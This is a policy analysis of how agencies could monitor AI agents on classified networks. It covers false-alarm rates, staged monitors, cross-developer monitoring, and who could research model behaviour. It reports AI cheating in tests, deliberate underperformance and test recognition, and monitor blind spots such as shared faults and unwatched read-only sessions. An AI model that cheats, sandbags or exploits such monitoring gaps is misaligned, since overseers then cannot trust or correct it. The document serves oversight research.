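A monitor trained on civilian data learns to treat creating false identities, breaking into computers and hiding information as signs of misbehavior. On an intelligence agency's network, these may be assigned work. The monitor has to distinguish authorized from unauthorized deception, often using only a transcript.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agency's agents complete a million sessions a month, 20,000 of them for a deception unit. If the monitor wrongly flags 20% of the unit's sessions and 1% of the rest, the unit would produce 4,000 of the 13,800 false alarms and take up 29% of the reviewers' time, despite accounting for only 2% of the sessions.

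Giving the monitor each agent's authorization would be better than exempting the unit, because an exemption would remove monitoring from the agents that practise deception every day. If the task order permits a false company name in messages to a foreign target, the monitor can ignore that name in those messages and still flag it in a report to the unit's commander. Retraining the monitor on examples from the unit would also help, but cleared staff would have to label them, and the resulting monitor might be too highly classified to use elsewhere.

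### The burden of false alarms

No agency could have people read a million sessions a month, so software has to review them first. The monitor's results in AISI's cheating study are evidence for automated review, but they come from simulated networks where most of the work was hacking. Researchers have also designed control protocols for models that may be misaligned, combining automated monitors, restrictions and human checks.

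When serious harm is rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the million sessions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct. If each alert took five minutes to review, cleared staff would spend about 830 hours a month on them, the full-time work of about five people.

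Five minutes per alert is also optimistic. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an agent used someone else's password, but may need half an hour to decide whether an omission from a summary was reasonable. At half an hour each, the same alerts would take about 5,000 hours. A reviewer who has closed a thousand false alarms in a row will also be inclined to close the next alert, even if it is real.

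Screening in stages reduces the work. A monitor that uses little compute checks every session, a slower and more capable one checks only the sessions the first one flags, and people review only those that both flag. The rates in this table are again invented, and the second monitor's rates apply only to the sessions the first one flags.

| Design | Harmful sessions that reach staff | False alarms that reach staff | Staff hours at 5 minutes each |
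|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 10,000 | 834 |
| Second monitor added: 90% and 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 9 |
| The same, but the second monitor repeats 20% of the false alarms | 8.1 | 2,000 | 167 |
| Broader first monitor (98% and 5%), stricter second (95% and 2%) | 9.3 | 1,000 | 84 |

The second row is too optimistic because it assumes that a harmless session wrongly flagged by the first monitor is no more likely than any other harmless session to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, the flagged sessions are the ones that look most like misconduct, so the third row is more realistic. The fourth row shows why the first monitor should flag more sessions. A false alarm at that stage uses only computing time, and the whole system then catches more harm than the single monitor with about a tenth of the staff work.

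Narrow permissions also help here. If agents can change records or send messages in only 50,000 of the million sessions, and those include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, the original single monitor would need to check only those 50,000. It would catch about 7 harmful sessions and raise 500 false alarms, which would take staff about 42 hours to review. But nobody would be watching the read-only sessions, where an agent could still distort a summary.

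Random checks would rarely find what the monitors miss. If one of the 990,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, reading 1,000 of them at random gives about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Planting faults is a better way to measure how well a monitor works.

The false-alarm rate also limits what a monitor may do by itself. If every alert from the single monitor shut down a session, staff would lose 10,000 legitimate jobs a month, some of them during operations. An alert could instead pause the agent's next irreversible step and let the rest of the work continue.

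### A second developer's model as monitor

CNAS recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive settings consider buying models from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another's work. A monitor from the same developer as the agent may have the same faults from training and fail to flag problems in the agent's conduct. CNAS adds that the second model must be truly independent and close enough to the first in ability to assess its work.

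The Pentagon already has agreements with several developers, so it could meet the first condition fairly easily. Independence is harder to establish. Developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, and one company's model may have learned from another's output. AISI found cheating in every model it tested from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so models from different developers can have the same kind of fault. If a monitor shared a fault behind three of the ten harmful sessions and missed all three, it could detect at most 70% of the harmful sessions.

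The choice of model version also matters. Even if they come from different companies, two models that rarely refuse requests might both be too lenient as monitors, just as Anthropic's Opus variant was too lenient as a grader.

A second supplier also requires another contract, another security authorization and more computing on classified hardware. CNAS acknowledges that agencies must weigh this against the savings from buying a single product at scale. If the rival model read every session in full, the computing bill might nearly double. In a staged system, it would read only the 1% of sessions that a cheaper monitor had flagged, about 10,000 a month, and the cost would be much easier to justify.

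Fixed rules take even fewer resources to run. A program that raises an alert whenever an agent opens a file outside its task has no training in common with any model. It cannot judge whether a summary is honest, so it can supplement a second model but not replace it. The joint guidance also recommends layering simple rules with machine-learning filters.

CNAS offers no measurements of how often two developers' models miss the same thing, but an agency could test this before paying for both. Suppose it plants 200 faults in a set of logs and each model misses 20. If their errors were independent, about two faults would get past both models. If 15 get past both, the second model would catch only five of the 20 the first missed, and the agency might do better to spend the money on more reviewers.

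## Which research only the deploying state can do

Planting faults in an agency's own logs, to see how many its staff and monitors catch, is a study that no university could run from outside. Several other studies seem to need the same access. The argument that only the deploying state can do them has four premises:

1. How a model behaves depends on the data, tools and instructions it works with.
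2. On a classified network, these are secret.
3. Mock-ups and other substitutes do not reproduce them well enough.
4. The state cannot give anyone outside it access to the real ones.

If all four premises hold, public research cannot fill the gap. If some fail, a state could still use the argument as an excuse to keep outsiders away, so each premise is worth testing.

### Testing the premises

There is strong evidence that behaviour depends on the setting. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on OpenAI's test than on AISI's. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a list of research challenges from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says that today's benchmarks for agents "do not credibly predict real-world performance". Eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January.

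Some of a model's behaviour stays the same across settings. When Anthropic put four models in the same situation, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the others. Outsiders can find a fault like that in the public version of a model, even if they cannot say how often it would appear on a classified network.

Secrecy also covers less than the argument implies. The content of files may be secret, but the features that affect an agent can be ordinary, such as a file's length, a contradiction between two files or a folder the agent cannot open. An agency could tell researchers that a typical task involves 40 files, three of them locked, without revealing what any file is about. Instructions are harder to describe safely, especially for deception operations.

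The premise about substitutes is the most open to dispute. The differences between a mock-up and a real enclave matter only if they change what the model does. CNAS wants the government to build realistic replicas of national security systems, like the cyber ranges where military hackers practise. DARPA wants testers to intervene during a run, for example by suddenly disrupting the agent's surroundings, because a capable agent can learn to recognize a fixed test. Both ideas would probably improve the mock-ups, but nobody can measure the improvement without also running the same model on the real network.

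The state could start by comparing an agent's failure rates in a mock-up and a real enclave. If the rates were close, outsiders could do most of the remaining work on mock-ups. If the real rate were three times higher, they could at least adjust their results for the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate, the state would need about 2,300 independent runs in each setting. For 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500. The agent could finish 2,300 runs quickly, but checking the results by hand, at ten minutes each, would take almost 400 hours.

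Outsiders can do some of this research if an agency installs an open-weight model, because they have the same model and lack only the agency's data and setting. They can examine its internal workings and fine-tune it on invented secret files. This does not help with the closed models that OpenAI, Google and xAI supply, and alignment varies too much between models for results from open models to be safely applied to closed ones.

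People outside government can have access to classified AI work. OpenAI says its own cleared researchers will be involved in its classified work, and Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the National Security Agency. CNAS proposes that agencies give more experts security clearances in advance and keep them on standby through existing contracts with developers. It also proposes that agencies use their purchasing to support independent evaluators, because different evaluators catch different mistakes.

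Universities may get some access as well. DARPA runs the AI Forge program with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, and university teams in it will use frontier companies' models and computing power. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) lists secure facility clearances and "operationally-relevant data" among the things the program's members will exchange. DARPA's notice to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), includes a yes-or-no question about whether they can support classified research. But DARPA also expects to admit permanent residents as key researchers, and they usually cannot hold a clearance. DARPA therefore probably has mostly unclassified projects in mind, and the operationally relevant data may be a realistic imitation of real operational data.

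Researchers could also study classified logs without seeing them. In March, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). On a classified network, a researcher might write an analysis program and test it on invented logs. Cleared staff would then read the code, run it on the real logs and release a few totals. Like brief alerts to a central office, this method can detect forbidden actions but not slanted summaries, and a researcher who got a strange total could not examine the cases behind it.

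People outside government can do much of the research, but they still need the state's permission and data, and they can publish only what it agrees to release.

### Five questions that need real data

For five questions, public research can supply methods and rough expectations but not the answer.

| Question | Data needed | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave on real classified tasks? | Complete logs of real tasks, with the permissions in force | The same version on matching mock tasks |
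| Does fine-tuning on secret data change its alignment? | The model before and after fine-tuning | A copy fine-tuned on similar public text |
| How accurate are monitors on real traffic? | Real sessions, some with planted faults | The same monitors on unclassified sessions |
| How well do supervisors catch errors? | Officers' decisions on requests with planted errors | Officers with lighter and heavier workloads |
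| How often do incidents really happen? | The number of runs and all detected incidents | Two independent searches of the same logs |

An agency could study a model's behaviour on real tasks without putting operations at risk by rerunning finished tasks on a sealed copy of the network. It could also give an old and a new version of the model the same tasks and examine only the differences, which DARPA calls "diff testing". If the two versions behaved differently on 150 of 5,000 tasks, reviewers would read 150 pairs of results instead of 5,000. Diff testing cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. The model might also notice that it is running on a copy of the network, for instance because nobody answers its messages.

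The fine-tuning study needs three copies of the model, one left unchanged, one trained on public text and one trained on secret text, because any fine-tuning may change behaviour. If misaligned answers rose from 0.3% in the unchanged copy to 1.0% after training on public text and 1.1% after training on secret text, most of the change would come from fine-tuning in general, which outsiders can study. If the copy trained on secret text reached 4%, something in that text would be raising the rate, and only people with security clearance could look for it. That copy might also repeat what it had learned, so the agency would have to treat its weights as secret, and the developer could no longer audit it in its own laboratory.

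The agency would also need to know what the developer did before delivery, but for now it mostly has to trust the developer's account. CNAS recommends research on cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove claims about its training data without revealing trade secrets.

The main difficulty in testing monitors is getting enough realistic faults. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. That range is narrow enough to reject a bad monitor but too wide to choose between two good ones. Staff should write some of the faults to resemble their unit's own work, especially in deception units.

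Hospitals and airlines can study whether busy people approve a machine's suggestions by habit, and their results would probably apply to officers too, but they cannot show whether an analyst who has followed one foreign army for ten years notices a missing report about it. An agency could test this in an exercise by randomly assigning some analysts 40 approval requests a day and others 200, with errors planted at the same rate in both groups. It should also count the legitimate requests that analysts reject, since an analyst who rejected everything would catch every error. Afterwards, the agency has to remove the planted errors from its records so that nobody acts on them.

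The rate of real incidents is the hardest to measure because nobody has a complete list. A method ecologists use to count animals could help. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents in a month's logs, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents and that there were about 60 in total. The teams found 50 between them, so both missed about 10. The estimate would be too low if some incidents are hard for everybody to spot, as subtle omissions probably are.

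### Who could do the work

No existing body combines full access, expertise in misalignment and distance from the program it would judge.

| Body | Access to real use | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating agency | Full | Knows the work, but has few alignment specialists | Low |
| DARPA and IARPA | Whatever operating agencies share | Strong at organizing outside research | Moderate |
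| National laboratories | Cleared staff and secure computers, but not other agencies' logs | Strong in computing and testing | Moderate |
| CAISI | Tests in classified environments | Experienced in testing capabilities | Low in practice |
| AISI | No known access to US networks | Strong in alignment | Outside US control, but part of the British government |
| Inspectors general | Broad legal access within their own agencies | Auditing and investigation | High in law |

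The Pentagon already has to assess its major AI systems by 2028 but lacks the staff to do it. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed standards for hiring people with expertise in alignment research and rotations of at least 90 days at AI companies and laboratories. This would help with the shortage, but the staff would work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, and under the proposal they would do much more work on Chinese AI than on the behaviour of models the Pentagon already uses.

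DARPA's AI Forge is the most relevant program. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, each of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. The program's research challenges include tracing failures that develop over many steps and estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, both of which bear directly on incident rates. The program is young and, according to GovSignals, had 129 participating institutions but no active projects in late August. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes another effort, CLARA, which combines machine learning with formal reasoning so that engineers can verify the result. CLARA is meant for new kinds of systems and will not explain how today's models behave.

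IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, has run a program called TrojAI on detecting backdoors in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne want DARPA, IARPA or similar agencies to hire three program managers for subverted-model detection, AI infrastructure security, and AI control. They argue that market incentives alone are not enough to get this work funded. Research agencies can organize the work well, but they would still need an operating agency to hand over its logs.

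The national laboratories, some of which design American nuclear weapons, have cleared scientists and secure supercomputers. The Energy Department, which oversees them, will spend $434 million on its Genesis Mission in the first year, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. That is about 43 times CAISI's annual budget, but it pays for using AI in science. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists subjects such as fusion energy, chip design and particle accelerators. The laboratories could probably do alignment work well if somebody paid for it.

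CAISI has more direct experience with frontier models, and said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its TRAINS Taskforce lets specialists from other agencies take part, which could bring together people who have access to real logs and people who know how to test models.

AISI probably has the best alignment expertise of any government body. Its chief scientist led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and the Reflection Team at OpenAI (Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*). AISI could do research for the British Ministry of Defence that it cannot do for the Pentagon. Public figures for its budget conflict. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* gives £100 million through 2030, or about £14 million a year, while another figure is eight times CAISI's $10 million. The lower figure is probably out of date or covers only part of the money.

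Inspectors general can demand records and report to Congress, so they are well suited to checking whether an agency counted honestly, but they are not an obvious choice to design a fine-tuning experiment. Their independence also has limits, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

In the most practical arrangement, the operating agency would supply logs and subject experts, a cleared team from CAISI or a national laboratory would design and run the studies, and an inspector general would confirm that the team had received all the logs it asked for. Without that check, an agency could make its results look better by withholding logs from the unit with the most problems.

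### Evaluation or alignment research

Supporters of government institutes such as CAISI and AISI disagree about how far the institutes' work should go. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentary written before CAISI was renamed, favours a nonregulatory body that concentrates on measuring what models can do. It argues that "AI safety" under President Biden covered everything from algorithmic bias to existential risk, which made it unworkable as an agenda and politically divisive, and that an institute that measures hacking skill has a much clearer job.

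There are other reasons to keep an institute small and focused. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that several institutes struggle to recruit and keep technical staff because AI companies pay much more. An institute that invents a way to align models may find it hard to judge fairly whether the method works. Some alignment research would also make it easier for officials to misuse AI.

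Kore and Dhawan nevertheless count safety research among the three main purposes of such institutes, along with evaluation and information sharing. The best argument for research is that evaluators need it for their own work. No reliable test is available for a model that deliberately underperforms or recognizes when it is being tested, so an institute that wants one has to help develop it.

CNAS wants CAISI to add alignment to its work, mainly by testing for strategic deception, hidden communication between models and similar problems. It assigns foundational alignment research to DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation, so its position is closer to the narrow view than it may seem. The sharper disagreement is over whether testing should cover only what a model can do or also what it tends to do.

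All five questions about classified use concern measurement, so an institute could work on them without developing new training methods. Its mandate would have to cover models' behaviour as well as their capabilities, because an institute limited to studying hacking and weapons knowledge could not answer any of the five.

### A state judging its own systems

The state would both use these models and judge whether they are safe. It has good reasons to want the truth, since its own soldiers and secrets are at risk. But the officials who approved a system may not want the truth if a bad result would delay their program or embarrass them, and they may also have the power to classify that result.

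CAISI's recent history shows how quickly an institute can lose control of its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed sources, that in June administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they implemented a new executive order. The sources also said the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started in April. OpenAI and other companies lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. CAISI's independence from the government looks weak if the companies it tests have to defend it, and relying on their support may also make it less independent of them.

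Some precautions would make self-assessment more credible. The research team could set its measures and pass marks before seeing any logs, and deposit them with the inspector general. It could send its report to the agency and the congressional committees at the same time, so that the agency could comment on it but not quietly shelve it. Funding from outside the program under study would also help. These precautions would fail if officials could replace the team's leader at will.

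Secrecy also prevents ordinary replication. When AISI published its cheating rates, other researchers could test the same models and check the results. Outside researchers couldn't do that for a secret study, so a mistake might go uncorrected for years. For example, several agencies could buy the same poor monitor because a study miscounted its errors.

A second cleared team can repeat a secret study, however. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, have long reviewed each other's classified work. Two laboratories could do the same for AI by separately analysing the same logs. Britain or Australia could repeat a study on their own classified networks, which would test whether a result depends on one agency's habits. Cleared reviewers form a small community, though, and may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

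### What the state could publish

Methods would be the easiest thing for a state to release. It could publish a study's design, the code for analysing logs and an invented data set for testing the code. Outside statisticians could then find mistakes in the analysis without knowing the results. DARPA already prefers open-source licences for the results of AI Forge. Testers may still keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data.

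Absolute figures need more care. The number of runs might reveal how heavily an agency relies on AI, and a spy could use a monitor's detection rate to estimate how likely a poisoned model is to get past it. A ratio between results on real tasks and results in a published mock-up reveals much less. For example, reporting that agents failed between one and two times as often on the real tasks would help outsiders judge how far to trust their own experiments while revealing almost nothing about operations to an adversary.

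The agency could also try to reproduce a secret finding on a public model. Suppose it discovers that AI agents omit a source, without saying so, when two classified reports contradict each other. Its researchers could write pairs of contradictory reports about an invented country, test a public model on them and publish the full experiment. Outsiders could repeat it, and developers could fix the fault without learning where it first appeared. If the effect disappeared with the invented reports, the agency would know that they lacked something important, even if it could not say so publicly.

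American policy is moving towards more secrecy. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Keeping measures against hackers secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify withholding the number of errors missed by supervisors from the officials who must decide how many supervisors to hire. Unpublished findings also often fail to reach other agencies.

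### Publishing methods between rivals

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should publish their alignment methods even though rivals will use them. Its example is an American discovery of a better way to detect deceptive outputs. According to the essay, keeping the discovery secret would leave rivals with less safe models and just as likely to lose control of their AI, while publishing it would make everyone's models safer and let the United States keep its lead in capability.

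The essay concedes that alignment and capability overlap. Training on human feedback, for instance, makes models both better behaved and more useful. The essay proposes publishing work that is mostly about safety, such as interpretability tools (which help explain a model's internal workings), monitoring systems and test results. From the rest, it proposes removing details that would improve capability. It argues that agencies are unlikely to agree voluntarily and that legislatures would have to compel them, as they do with audits.

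The claim that publication "costs nothing strategically" is too strong. If trust limits how much authority commanders can give AI, as CNAS argues, publishing a good alignment method would strengthen a rival's forces. Publishing a backdoor detector would also help an attacker design a backdoor that the detector misses.

How much research a state should publish depends on whether it fears a rival with dependable military AI more than a rival whose AI acts against everyone's intentions. Unreliable AI could start a war that neither government wanted, so there is a reasonable case for sharing tests that help a commander recognize an unreliable agent and keep it away from weapons. Details of how to get past a particular monitor should stay secret.

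Sharing tests is also easier than setting up a formal inspection regime like the one for nuclear material, which the essay recommends as well. States would have to agree to give inspectors access to the networks they protect most closely. No agreement is needed to use a published test. For example, a Chinese unit that had copied a DeepSeek model onto a closed network could run the test there without telling anyone.
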